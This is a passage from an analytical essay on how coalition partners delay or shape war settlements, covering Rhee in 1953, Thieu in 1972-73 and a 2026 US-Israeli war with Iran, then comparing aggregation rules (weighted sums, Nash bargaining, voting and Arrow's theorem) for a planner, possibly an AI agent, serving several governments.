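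The UN Command announced that the South Korean government had planned the escape at its highest level, and Rhee issued a statement the same morning defending it under the Geneva Convention and "the principles of human rights". The number of prisoners who escaped is uncertain. Historians usually give about 27,000, which includes men who got out on the following nights. The CIA's *South Korean Units Assist in Release of 29,000 Prisoners* (1953), dated the day after the escape, gives a higher figure.

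Because of the release, the Americans could no longer keep a promise they had made to the enemy. It also made the Chinese and North Koreans wonder whether the UN Command could hold the South Korean army to a ceasefire.

Washington had been expecting trouble from Rhee, and American officers had a contingency plan, EVERREADY, for taking control in South Korea if its government turned against the UN Command. Records published by the Office of the Historian show that officials considered the plan that spring and decided on a security pact instead. On 6 June, in his *Letter to President Syngman Rhee of Korea*, Eisenhower (1953) offered to negotiate a defence treaty promptly after an armistice.

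So the treaty was on offer twelve days before Rhee opened the camps. When the American ambassador delivered Eisenhower's protest on 19 June, Rhee had his acting prime minister read it aloud. *The Ambassador in Korea (Briggs) to the Department of State*, a telegram sent the same day, quotes Rhee's response that if the two countries had to go separate ways, "let us at all events part as friends."

Eisenhower sent Walter Robertson, an assistant secretary of state, to bargain. By 27 June the US government was prepared to begin treaty negotiations immediately, give economic aid, and support a South Korean army of about 20 divisions, according to a telegram in the Office of the Historian collection. It also offered a high-level meeting to prepare for the political conference on Korea's future that would follow the armistice.

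Rhee wanted the United States to pledge to resume fighting if the conference following the armistice failed. In return, he would not obstruct the armistice. Robertson, in *The Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)*, called what to do after such a failure "the only real issue now facing us". With that pledge, Rhee could have treated the armistice as a pause of a few months. The Americans would not give it, but they were willing to walk out of a sham conference with him and consult about what to do next.

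The Americans also made the treaty depend on Rhee's behaviour. On 8 July Robertson gave him a message from Senate leaders of both parties, who would support a treaty as long as confidence in South Korea's willingness to cooperate did not fall any further (Office of the Historian). Rhee could no longer hope for support in Congress against the president.

The next day Rhee was still hedging. He said he had not rejected the truce and was thinking of leaving his troops under the UN Command as long as it did nothing he considered contrary to Korea's interests. The telegram of 9 July in the Office of the Historian records shows that Robertson suspected him of avoiding a clear answer that would let the Americans break off the talks. Clark was ready to settle for a promise from Rhee not to obstruct the armistice and to leave the army under Clark's command, with no time limit stated.

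Rhee put the first half of this in a letter that day. The Chinese and North Koreans wanted more than general assurances and insisted that the commanders on each side enforce a complete ceasefire on every unit under their control. Clark thought of using Rhee's letter to satisfy them, but according to Korean War Online, Robertson had agreed not to publish it while negotiations continued. In mid-July the Chinese army launched a large offensive, mainly against South Korean divisions, and pushed them back several miles, which must have reminded Rhee how he would fare alone.

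The commanders signed the armistice on 27 July. Rhee never signed it, but it took effect anyway. In *President Eisenhower to the President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee)*, Eisenhower (1953) thanked him that day for agreeing not to obstruct it "in spite of your misgivings".

The armistice gave Rhee nothing he had asked for. Korea stayed divided and the Chinese stayed in the north until 1958. He made his gains outside the text. Nobody could return the freed prisoners to the camps, the United States paid for a large South Korean army, and the two governments signed a defence treaty on 1 October. The University of Maryland's *Summary Memorandum, US-ROK Mutual Defense Treaty (August 6)* (1953) covers twelve further requests he made to the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, including one for moral and material support if South Korea resumed the war. When the US Senate approved the treaty,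 it ruled out such support by adding an understanding that the United States would help only against an external attack. The political conference failed in 1954, and the war did not resume.

Eisenhower's letter of 6 June had already offered to negotiate a treaty after the armistice, so Rhee did not win that offer by releasing the prisoners. The release may have brought the negotiations forward to "immediately", and it probably also persuaded Washington that Rhee was capable of worse. The treaty also appealed to the Americans because an ally that depends on a guarantee can lose it by starting a war.

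### Thieu and the October draft

Nguyen Van Thieu, the president of South Vietnam, had less to threaten with. In early October 1972 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and Le Duc Tho, North Vietnam's negotiator, produced a draft agreement in Paris. The United States would withdraw its remaining troops within 60 days and get its prisoners back. North Vietnam dropped its demand that Thieu leave office, and both Vietnamese sides would stop fighting and stay where they were. The draft did not require North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South, who probably numbered more than 140,000.

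Kissinger and Tho had planned a signing for 31 October. Thieu had taken no part in the talks and saw the text only when Kissinger brought it to Saigon in the third week of October. He rejected it, objecting above all to the North Vietnamese troops and to a proposed council of reconciliation, which he considered a coalition government in disguise. North Vietnam then broadcast the main terms to embarrass the Americans into signing, and Kissinger told reporters that peace was at hand.

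Nixon could have signed without Saigon in October, but a public break would have made him appear to be abandoning an ally, and he did not need a quick peace because he was about to win re-election by a landslide. He rushed aircraft, tanks and guns to South Vietnam before an agreement could restrict deliveries. He had Kissinger present Thieu's list of 69 changes in Paris, but North Vietnam rejected most of them. On 14 November he wrote to Thieu that if North Vietnam broke the agreement, he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action".

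The talks broke down in December, and American bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days over Christmas. Historians disagree about the purpose of the bombing. It pressed North Vietnam to resume talks, but it also showed Thieu that Nixon was prepared to use force on his behalf. The agreement that followed was close to the October draft, which suggests that the bombing was at least partly meant to reassure Saigon.

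In January Nixon added a deadline to the promises. He told Thieu on the 14th that he would initial the agreement on 23 January and sign it on the 27th, "if necessary, alone". If he had to sign alone, he said, he would have to tell the public that Thieu was obstructing peace, and American aid would end. He also arranged for Senators Barry Goldwater and John Stennis, who had been among Saigon's firmest supporters, to warn Thieu publicly. Thieu gave in on 21 January.

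Thieu resisted for three months and got some changes in wording. The new text made it a little clearer that the council was not a government, and it mentioned the demilitarised zone between North and South, which supported his claim that South Vietnam was a separate state. He kept his office, which the October draft had already allowed, but the North Vietnamese troops stayed in the South.

Thieu mainly got equipment and promises from Nixon, made in secret letters that Congress had never voted on. Congress banned American combat operations in Indochina from 15 August 1973 and then cut aid, while the Watergate scandal destroyed Nixon's authority and ended his presidency. North Vietnam took Saigon on 30 April 1975.

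Rhee's guarantee outlasted Thieu's partly because it was a treaty with the Senate's consent, which binds a government more firmly than a president's private letters. But American troops also stayed in South Korea, behind a continuous front line with the enemy on the other side. In South Vietnam, the Americans had left and the enemy was already inside the country, so a treaty might not have saved Thieu. He had been right to object to the most important clause, which let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, but he lacked the means to change it.

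### The United States and Israel against Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. Netanyahu said the aims were to degrade Iran's military, eradicate its nuclear and ballistic missile programmes and topple its government. President Trump announced that the opening attack had killed Iran's supreme leader, and he urged Iranians to "take back" their country. According to the Associated Press article *Netanyahu and Trump are at odds over the war they started together*, it soon emerged that Trump wanted a quick win, while Netanyahu wanted a complete one even if it took much longer.

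Iran's government survived. It fired on Israel and on US allies in the Gulf and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. Fuel prices rose sharply, and the war became very unpopular in the United States, where Trump's party faced elections in November. Israel had meanwhile also begun a campaign against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, and had occupied much of southern Lebanon.

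Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire between the United States and Iran on 8 April. Iran refused to negotiate further unless the fighting in Lebanon stopped too, and Trump seemed to accept this condition in order to reopen the strait. Netanyahu wanted to keep the two wars separate and continue the one in Lebanon. He could therefore disrupt the American talks without openly opposing them, because every Israeli bomb on Beirut gave Iran a reason to leave the talks or retaliate.

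At the start of June Trump told Netanyahu in an angry phone call not to strike Beirut. Trump later admitted that he had sworn and called Netanyahu crazy. Netanyahu held off that day, but on Sunday 7 June Israeli aircraft hit a building in the city, killing two people, according to the Lebanese authorities. Iran fired missiles at Israel. Trump urged restraint and told the Financial Times, "I call all the shots", but within hours Israel bombed Iran. The Associated Press' *Israel and Iran appear to pause strikes after trading fire* (2026) describes this as the first exchange of fire between the two countries since the April ceasefire. Both countries then backed away. Trump called the Israeli strike "unnecessary", as Israel National News' *Trump* (2026) reported.

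Unnamed sources make these public events look less like defiance. One person familiar with the discussions told the Associated Press that both governments understood how hard it would be for Netanyahu politically not to respond. In a similar episode in March, Trump said he had told Netanyahu not to attack an Iranian gas field, but two unnamed sources said the US government had known of the plan beforehand. An ally can benefit from showing anger in public, since the enemy may then believe it had no part in the attack. But the unnamed sources have their own reasons to play down a quarrel, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether this was defiance.

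### A settlement that covered Israel without its signature

Pakistan's prime minister announced a US-Iranian agreement on 14 June. Israel had bombed Beirut again a few hours earlier, in response to rocket fire that Trump described as "small and meaningless". Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the 14-paragraph memorandum on 17 June. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out the terms:

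- The United States, Iran "and their allies" declared a permanent end to military operations on all fronts, including Lebanon.
- The Strait of Hormuz would reopen at once, and Iran and Oman would define how to run it in future.
- Iran repeated that it would never acquire nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed to deal with its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it inside Iran under international supervision.
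- The United States committed itself to lifting all sanctions.
- The two governments would negotiate a final nuclear deal within 60 days, which they could extend by mutual consent.

The first of these terms committed Israel to stop fighting, but Israel was not a party to the deal. Netanyahu said on the record that Israeli forces would stay in southern Lebanon and keep their "freedom of action" against Hezbollah. Israeli officials had already complained that the emerging deal fell short of Israel's war aims (Eichner, 2026, *Trump attacks Iran as Israeli officials rage over emerging nuclear deal*). A senior official told Reuters that nobody in the leadership disagreed (*‘Terrible’ US-Iran deal could deepen Netanyahu’s rift with Trump*, 2026).

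The fuller text of that report, in Ammon News' *Netanyahu and Trump on collision course* (2026), explains the complaint. Trump and Netanyahu had both cited Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups to justify the war, but neither subject was thought to be on the agenda for the 60 days. Israeli officials expected an extension, which would stop Israel from attacking while its concerns went unaddressed. Two admitted that Trump's announcement of a deal had surprised them and that Israel had little influence over the talks. The officials all spoke anonymously, but their account agrees with the published terms.

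A clash in the Strait of Hormuz broke the ceasefire about two weeks after the announcement, although Israel had a motive and the means to wreck the memorandum. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. On 7 July Trump declared the agreement "over". A senior Iranian official later claimed that the United States had violated it within 48 hours. *Everything depends on Trump* (Crissy, 2026) reported that American jets struck Iran without Israel for several nights in early August, and that the Israeli government learned from a post by Trump that he had cancelled a larger attack.

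The memorandum's 60 days ran out on 17 August with no final deal. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* cites a Saudi channel's report of an extension and an Iranian official's denial that anyone was discussing one. The two sides were stuck mainly on the strait and the nuclear programme. A ceasefire in Lebanon was also a condition for moving to the next stage, so Israel's campaign there was an obstacle to a final agreement. But the memorandum would probably have failed even without that campaign, because the United States and Iran could not agree on who controlled the strait.

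### The strike that Israel called off in November

Netanyahu lost his majority in Israel's election on 27 October. By the time the new parliament was sworn in on 10 November, the president had asked Gadi Eisenkot, a former general, to form a government (Scheer, 2026, *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government*). Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker prime minister and wanted to attack Iran again.

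Accounts of how close Netanyahu came to striking Iran rely on unnamed officials. A regional security official and a regional diplomat said that he had asked Washington for permission, according to the Associated Press' *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week* (2026). The diplomat said that Israel would carry out the strike alone but wanted American help against the counterattack, and that it met resistance. The security official said that Israel had been "a step away" from striking. That official had worked to prevent the attack and may have overstated how close it was, as people who have averted something often do.

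The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu criticizes Trump's delay in Iran strike decision* quotes an unnamed US official who warned that an unapproved strike would end Netanyahu's relationship with Trump. According to two Israeli sources it cites, Netanyahu told his security cabinet on 30 November that each day Trump put off deciding was in effect a decision not to strike, because Democrats would control Congress from January.

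Ravid (2026), in *Trump to Axios*, reports Trump's view that Israel should settle who will govern it before it attacks Iran. Trump also said he had not given Netanyahu a green light. Ravid points out that on the day before the war began in February, Trump claimed to be undecided when he had already ordered the strikes. Two US officials thought he meant what he said this time.

If the diplomat is right about the request, American leverage lay in missile defense. Israel could reach Iran without help but was much less willing to face Iran's missiles alone. Despite the decline in leverage that the Brookings study describes, the United States could therefore still stop an attack nine months in by withholding help with that defense.

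Israel was also divided. Renewed fighting would have made it harder for Eisenkot to replace Netanyahu, who had reportedly offered to hand over power only after he "finishes the job" with Iran. Eisenkot told Netanyahu that he would oppose any attack that was not part of a wider American-led move. An outgoing government can thus veto a peace on its country's behalf, which gives its partners good reason to wait for its successor.

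On 1 December Trump said that the United States was no longer looking for an agreement with Iran "in any way, shape, or form". He said he was not trying to replace Iran's leaders, though he would not object if it happened, and indirect contacts continued (Benari 2026, *Trump*). Trump thought that a naval blockade of Iran made both a deal and new strikes unnecessary, although he had suggested that operations might resume in January. By 4 December he said it would "make sense" for Israel to strike once it had a new government. Iran insisted that its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, and ships there were still being attacked, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

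Israel is therefore rid of a settlement it disliked, mostly through the actions of others. But it has gained no terms on missiles or armed groups, and the government Netanyahu set out to topple is still in power.

### Whether more vetoes mean longer wars

If one objector can delay peace, a war with many potential objectors should last longer. David Cunningham tested this on civil wars in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006). He defined a veto player as a party that can continue the war by itself, so that no settlement can end the fighting without its consent. Using monthly data he collected on the parties to every civil war that had begun since the Second World War, he found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of the war.

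He gives several reasons. With more parties, fewer agreements suit everyone. Each party has more opponents to assess, and so more chances to misjudge one. Alliances shift during the talks. And each party would like to sign last, when the others have made their concessions and will offer the most for the final signature.

The first problem can grow quickly with the number of parties. If each party had an 80% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, two parties would both accept it 64% of the time and four would all accept it only 41% of the time.

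Causation could partly run the other way, because a long war gives rebel movements time to split and neighbours time to join in. A conflict that is hard to settle for other reasons may also attract more parties from the start. Monthly data help because they show who was fighting at each point, but they cannot account for a cause that nobody measured.

The effect should be weaker in a coalition of states, for several reasons. Partners share an enemy and much of their information, so their answers to a draft are not independent, although the arithmetic assumes they are. The strength they add can also bring concessions sooner. Above all, few partners are veto players by Cunningham's definition. Rhee and Thieu relied on the United States for ammunition, fuel and money, and neither could have fought on for long without it. Rhee delayed the Korean armistice by 39 days, counting from the morning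 he opened the camps, and Thieu delayed the Vietnam agreement by 88 days, counting from the planned signing. Both delays were short compared with the negotiations between the enemies, which had taken years.

Cunningham's later article *Blocking Resolution* (2010) comes closer to coalitions. It finds that civil wars with foreign intervention last substantially longer when the intervening state has an agenda separate from those of the local parties. One reason is that a settlement then needs the intervener's consent too. Another is that the intervener usually suffers less from the fighting than the people who live there, so it is in less of a hurry to settle. The second reason would fit a distant partner with its own aims, but it fits Rhee and Thieu badly, since they wanted to fight on in their own countries while their distant ally wanted to go home.

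To judge how long a coalition's war will last, it is more useful to count the partners that could keep the enemy fighting after the others stopped than to count all the members. NATO has many members, but it ended its war in Libya in about seven months. The number of partners that could prolong a war changes with supplies and geography. By that measure, Israel is a stronger veto holder than South Vietnam ever was, because it has its own air force and arms industry, and troops in Lebanon. Even so, it put off a strike in November when the United States would not help defend it.

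## Combining the partners' demands into one choice

A planner that serves several governments needs an aggregation rule to combine their different ideas of an acceptable ending into one plan. Economists and voting theorists have studied such rules for more than two centuries. Different rules can commit the same three governments to different war plans.

### Three partners and four endings

Suppose three states are fighting an enemy that has invaded one of them. A is the invaded state and supplies most of the troops. B is an outside power that has sent forces from far away. C is a neighbour that provides bases. They could fight for any of four endings:

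- S: stop now, with the enemy still on A's land
- R: restore the border
- W: restore the border and disarm the enemy
- X: remove the enemy's regime

| Partner | S | R | W | X | Walk-away payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the invaded state | 10 | 60 | 85 | 100 | 20 |
| B, the outside power | 40 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 35 |
| C, the neighbour with bases | 60 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

The numbers are invented to show how the rules work. Each one already accounts for the losses, expense and risk of the fighting needed to reach that ending. A wants as complete a victory as it can get. B mainly wants the border restored and would rather stop now than march on the enemy's capital. C fears retaliation and chaos next door, so it likes the war less the further the fighting goes beyond the border. For now, we assume that the partners report their values honestly and agree on how likely each plan is to work,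 although real partners often do neither.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave numbers like these a definite meaning by relating them to gambles. A values R at 60, which means it would be equally content with R for certain or with a gamble offering a 56% chance of X and a 44% chance of S. For C, W is as good as a coin toss between R and X. Economists call such numbers utilities. They have no natural unit, so multiplying all of A's numbers by ten would not change the choices they describe.

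### The endings that every partner accepts

A would rather leave than stop now, because S gives it 10 and leaving gives it 20. It therefore accepts only R, W and X. B accepts S, R and W, and C accepts only S and R. R is the only outcome all three accept.

A planner that knew these numbers would not need an aggregation rule to choose R, because any other plan would give at least one partner a reason to leave. Aggregation rules matter when the common set contains several outcomes or none, or when the planner's designers apply a rule without checking the common set first.

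R is also better than S for all three partners. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. S fails this test and the other three endings pass it, so a planner that used only this test would still have to choose between restoring the border, disarming the enemy and overthrowing its government.

### Adding up the values

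The simplest rule is to add the partners' values and choose the ending with the largest total. If all three partners count equally, R wins comfortably. The coalition might instead weight each partner by the force it contributes, say 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C.

| Ending | Total with equal weights | Total weighted by force |
|---|---|---|
| S | 110 | 21 |
| R | 230 | 68 |
| W | 195 | 77.5 |
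| X | 130 | 76 |

With weights based on force, the planner would choose W. But C gets only 40 from W and could get 50 by leaving, so it would leave and close its bases. A and B would then have to disarm the enemy without those bases, and the coalition could no longer achieve the total of 77.5.

The weights also leave W only just ahead of X. If A's weight rose to 0.75 and B's fell to 0.15, the planner would choose to overthrow the regime, and both B and C would rather leave than take part in that.

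A serious argument for weighting by force is that the partner that loses the most soldiers arguably deserves the most say. Governments might also send more troops if that gave them more influence. But troop numbers can be a poor measure of a partner's contribution. C has a weight of only 0.1, yet the campaign may be impossible without its bases, as the ground war of 1991 would have been without Saudi territory.

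The designers could keep the sum and prevent this failure by limiting the planner to the common set. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared AI agent that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities. Someone outside the system sets the weights, and the agent can choose only actions that satisfy hard limits concerning authority and confidentiality. A coalition could add the requirement that every partner gets at least its walk-away payoff. In the example, the planner would then choose R whatever the weights.

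### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

Adding may look like an arbitrary way to combine what governments want. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a planner has to do it if three conditions hold. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set them out as follows:

- Each individual's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. These require, among other things, that the individual can rank any two gambles and that its rankings never run in a circle.
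- The preferences of whoever chooses for the group satisfy the same axioms.
- If every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the chooser. If at least one prefers an option and nobody prefers the other, the chooser prefers it too.

Under these conditions, the planner's value for any option is a weighted sum of the partners' values, plus a constant, and every weight is positive. The proof relies on each partner valuing a coin toss between two endings at the average of its values for them. The planner must value coin tosses the same way, and it must agree with the partners whenever they agree with one another. No other way of combining the partners' values always meets both requirements.

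*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the result to a single agent, such as an AI system, that acts for several principals, such as states. If the principals share the same beliefs, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A planner that chose W would therefore act as if A counted for much more than C, even if nobody had given it any weights. No set of positive weights would lead it to choose S.

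Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights a coalition should use. Mongin and Pivato point out that the weights depend on the units in which each individual's utility is expressed. Multiplying all of A's numbers by the same positive factor wouldn't change A's preferences, but it could change the planner's choice. If A tripled its numbers and the planner still added them with equal weights, W would beat R by 365 to 350. If A multiplied them by ten, X would win.

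### Comparing what an ending is worth to two states

Adding the partners' utilities means comparing one partner's gains with another's losses. If the planner moves from R to W, A gains 25 points, B loses 20 and C loses 40. A planner that weights the partners equally and stays at R treats the 60 points B and C would lose as more important than the 25 A would gain.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that people compare one person's utility with another's all the time, for example when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. They estimate how someone with the other person's tastes and history would feel. He accepts that these estimates can be badly wrong, particularly for people from a very different culture, but says this does not make them meaningless.

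The problem is harder for governments because a state has no single mind whose view one could imagine taking, and its cabinet, army and public may value the same border differently. The governments would also have a stake in the answer.

A further objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that utilities based on gambles may not measure how strongly anybody wants something. A's value of 60 for R could mean that A badly wants its border back, or that A dreads risk so much that it would settle for R to avoid a gamble that might end in S. Mongin and Pivato think some critics have taken this objection too far. In their view, it shows that the axioms don't guarantee a measure of strength, but extra assumptions might still supply one.

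One way around the problem is to put every partner on the same scale, scoring its worst ending 0 and its best 1. The totals are then 2.56 for R, 2.00 for W, 1.00 for X and 0.92 for S. But this assumes that the difference between the best and worst endings matters as much to B, which is far from the enemy, as to A, which is fighting on its own land. A government whose survival is at stake would have good reason to object.

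The planner could also choose the ending whose worst-off partner does best, a rule that requires no adding and is modeled on the philosopher John Rawls's principle for judging societies. This again gives R, where no partner gets less than 60. With this rule the planner needs to compare the partners' levels but not their gains, so it has to know whether A at 60 is worse off than C at 80.

### Multiplying the gains

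In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) considers what bargain two people would reach when both can gain by cooperating. His rule needs no common unit. He measures each person's gain from what they would get without cooperating, which corresponds to the walk-away payoff. The solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two gains.

Nash derives this rule from a few conditions. The two never settle for an outcome if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing options they did not choose does not change their choice. He assumes that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Later theorists extended the rule to larger groups.

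In the example, R gives A a gain of 40, B a gain of 55 and C a gain of 30, and the product is 66,000. Every other ending leaves at least one partner below its walk-away payoff, so the planner chooses R. The planner has to exclude those endings before it multiplies, because two negative gains give a positive product. X gives gains of 80, −5 and −50, and their product is 20,000 even though B and C would both do better by walking away.

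If A multiplied all its numbers by ten, including its walk-away payoff, every product would grow tenfold and the planner would still choose R, so nobody would have to decide whether a point for A is worth as much as a point for C.

Now suppose C has gone home and A's and B's values stay the same. The product for W is 65 × 35, or 2,275, and for R it is 40 × 55, or 2,200, so W narrowly wins among the four endings. But losing C's bases could lower A's value for W. If that value fell from 85 to 82 and nothing else changed, R would win by 2,200 to 2,170.

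Nash also allowed bargainers to agree on a lottery. The best lottery for A and B by his measure has a 57.5% chance of W and a 42.5% chance of R, which gives a product of about 2,365. Governments are unlikely to draw lots over their war aims, and the loser could still leave the coalition afterwards. They might instead look for a compromise between R and W, such as disarming the enemy only near the border, although one or both might value it less than the lottery.

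The rule's main weakness, at least as a standard of fairness, is that it rewards partners for having good alternatives. If A's walk-away payoff were 10 instead of 20, the planner serving A and B would choose R. If the enemy then offered A better terms for a separate peace, raising that payoff to 20, the planner would switch to W, even though neither ending's payoff to A or B had changed. This can be defended as realistic, because a partner with a better alternative has more bargaining power. But a partner that would otherwise face the enemy alone would get less because it is desperate.

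Theorists have also questioned Nash's condition about options that disappear. If X becomes impossible, A's best possible outcome falls from 100 to 85. This might seem to weaken A's position, but it doesn't affect the choice under Nash's rule. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes the condition so that such shifts in bargaining power can affect the choice. The resulting rules divide each party's utility by the most that party could achieve, then multiply the results together, and can give some parties more weight than others.

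A coalition could weight Nash's product too. With A and B alone, giving B about 8% more weight than A is enough to change the choice from W back to R. While C is in the coalition, no weighting changes the choice, because R is the only ending that all three accept. This makes the product a better starting point than a plain sum for partners that are free to leave.

### When no ending suits everyone

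Suppose A's army advances, or the enemy offers A a generous separate peace, and A's walk-away payoff rises to 70. A now accepts only W and X. B still rejects X, and C still rejects both, so no ending is acceptable to every partner.

A planner that added up the values would still recommend R, with its total of 230, and A would then leave. Nash's rule gives no answer because no ending benefits all three.

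The partners could still agree if they compensated one another. C would accept W for a little more than 10 extra points. At W, A is 15 points above its new walk-away payoff and B is 35 above its own. If B gave up 12 points to give C something worth 12 points, the values at W would be 85 for A, 58 for B and 52 for C, and all three would prefer W to leaving. The compensation might be money for refugees, air defences for the bases or a promise to protect C from retaliation.

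B and C could also pay A to accept R, restoring the border, which is worth more in total than W. Nash showed that when two bargainers value money in the same way, they should choose the option with the largest total and then use money to share the gain equally. Extended to three partners, his rule selects R. R is worth 230 points in total and walking away is worth 155, so each partner would get a third of the 75-point gain, or 25 points more than its walk-away payoff. That would leave A with 95, B with 60 and C with 75. To reach this split, B would pay A 30 points and C would pay A 5.

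The United States won Syngman Rhee's grudging cooperation with the Korean armistice in much this way. But such trades are rarely as simple as the arithmetic. A dislikes R because the enemy keeps its weapons, and money does not remove that danger. Guarantees might remove it if A had better reason to trust them than Thieu had to trust Nixon's. Money and air defences may meet C's objection to W much more easily, so the partners might sensibly choose W even though R has the larger total.

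Timing is another difficulty, because C has to open its bases during the war but may not be due payment until afterwards, when its partners no longer need the bases. A partner that expects compensation also has a reason to exaggerate its objections. If walking away were worth more to the partners in total than even the best ending, no payment could hold the coalition together.

### Voting on the ending

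Governments might refuse to give the planner any numbers. They could more easily rank the endings and let the planner count votes.

The four endings lie on a line from the smallest aim to the largest. Each partner has a favourite and likes the other endings less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like this, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. B and C favour R and A favours X, so the median favourite is R. It beats S by three votes to none, and W and X by two votes to one.

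A majority vote ignores walk-away payoffs, so it can drive out the partner that loses. With A's walk-away payoff at 70, R would still win and A would still leave. If votes were weighted by force, A's 70% share would give it a majority by itself, and the coalition would always fight for X. The weighted sum used the same weights but gave W, because it also counted how much B and C disliked X.

Black's result also requires the endings to differ in only one respect. Partners often disagree about several things, such as how much land to recover and who will guarantee the peace. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under certain conditions, no alternative can defeat the average voter's favourite if replacing it requires a 64% majority. This rule can protect that choice in an electorate, but not in a coalition of three, because any two partners make up 67%.

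Even with a single line of aims, voting can fail if a partner dislikes the middle. Change C's preferences so that it wants to win fully or stop at once. It might fear that an enemy pushed back to the border, still armed and angry, would take revenge on the country that hosted the bases. Leave out W, and suppose the partners rank the other endings like this:

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
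|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | R | S |
| B | R | S | X |
| C | S | X | R |

A and C prefer removing the regime (X) to restoring the border (R). A and B prefer restoring the border to stopping now (S), but B and C prefer stopping now to removing the regime. So whichever ending the coalition chooses, two of its three members would prefer a different one.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Econlib, an economics website, applies it to Afghanistan, with imaginary groups of American voters choosing between moderate support for the Afghan government, a "forever war" and retreat.

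If the planner compares two endings, drops the loser and compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Starting with X against R leads to S, starting with R against S leads to X, and starting with S against X leads to R. The order in which someone typed in the options could therefore decide whether the war continues.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are more than two alternatives, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions: it produces a ranking without cycles for every possible combination of individual rankings, it ranks one alternative above another whenever everyone does, its ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two, and no single individual's preferences always prevail.

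A coalition can still find a workable rule if it gives up one of these conditions. Starr and Kravitz (2009) go through the options in *Salvaging Majority Rule*. If the group drops the ban on a dictator, it can appoint a king. The coalition's equivalent would be a lead partner with the final word. If the group rules out some combinations of rankings, it can use majority voting, as Black did. If it lets other alternatives affect how two are compared, it can use the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking.

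The Borda count has an awkward flaw for a planner that also drafts the options. The method gives each partner's last choice no points, the next one 1 point, and so on. In the voting cycle, S, R and X tie with 3 points each. Suppose somebody then proposes W, which A and C rank just below X and B ranks just below R. X and W now have 5 points each, and R and S have 4. No partner has changed its ranking of S, R and X, but the new option has moved X ahead of the other two. A staff officer or a planner could therefore influence the result just by deciding how many plans to draft.

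Relaxing the requirement for a consistent collective ranking helps less than one might expect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that keep the group's strict preferences consistent but allow its ties to be inconsistent. If Arrow's other conditions hold, every such rule gives each member of some subgroup a veto. NATO's Council works in much the same way. If A, B and C each had a veto in the original example, their rankings would establish only that R is better than S, leaving the choice among R, W and X undecided.

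Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the partners' rankings of the endings. It doesn't apply to weighted sums or Nash's product, because both use how much each partner values each ending. Nash's product also uses what each partner would get by leaving the coalition. A coalition can therefore avoid Arrow's problem if its governments are willing to reveal much more than their rankings.

### Who settles what the formula leaves open

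These rules leave open which weights to use, what to do if the common set is empty, and which of several possible side payments to make. Yang and colleagues argue that an AI agent needs an explicit rule for arbitrating conflicts between its users. They warn that a model without one may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often. A coalition could give the final decision to its lead partner, ask a neutral party to draft a compromise, or have the planner return the dispute to the governments.

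#### The lead partner decides

Giving one government the final word is fast, makes it clear whom to blame, and cannot produce a voting cycle. It is also easy to build into software. Yang and colleagues do this in one version of their model, where the agent may not satisfy a lower-ranking user's request at the expense of a higher-ranking user's conflicting one.

A supplies most of the force. With the original numbers, it would choose X if it considered only its own wishes. B and C would then leave, and A could end up with 20. If A foresaw this, it would choose R and get 60. A sensible lead partner therefore has less freedom than one might expect of a leader. It may also compensate a partner to get what it wants. If A's walk-away payoff is 70, A could choose W, give C slightly more than 10 of its own points and still come out ahead.

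The lead partner may misjudge how much the others will tolerate. The others also have less reason to join, or to put their forces under a planner that obeys somebody else. The partners may not agree on who leads. A has the most soldiers, but B might supply the aircraft and ammunition, and would expect its share of the command.

#### A neutral party drafts a compromise

A neutral drafter has no troops to protect and can propose terms that none of the partners would want to suggest first. If each partner can refuse the draft, none has to accept less than it would get by walking away. A shared planner might do this well because it could search thousands of combinations of war aims and side payments for ones that every partner would accept.

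But the drafter has power over the outcome whenever more than one draft would pass. With A's walk-away payoff at 70, all three partners could accept either W with a payment to C or R with a payment to A. A neutral who cared about saving lives might propose R, and one who feared another war in ten years might propose W. Neutrals also have their own interests, as Austria did when it drafted terms with France in the Crimean War. A software drafter would have no territorial interests, but its builders would have chosen how it scores the drafts, and they would probably work for one of the partners.

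#### The planner returns the dispute to the governments

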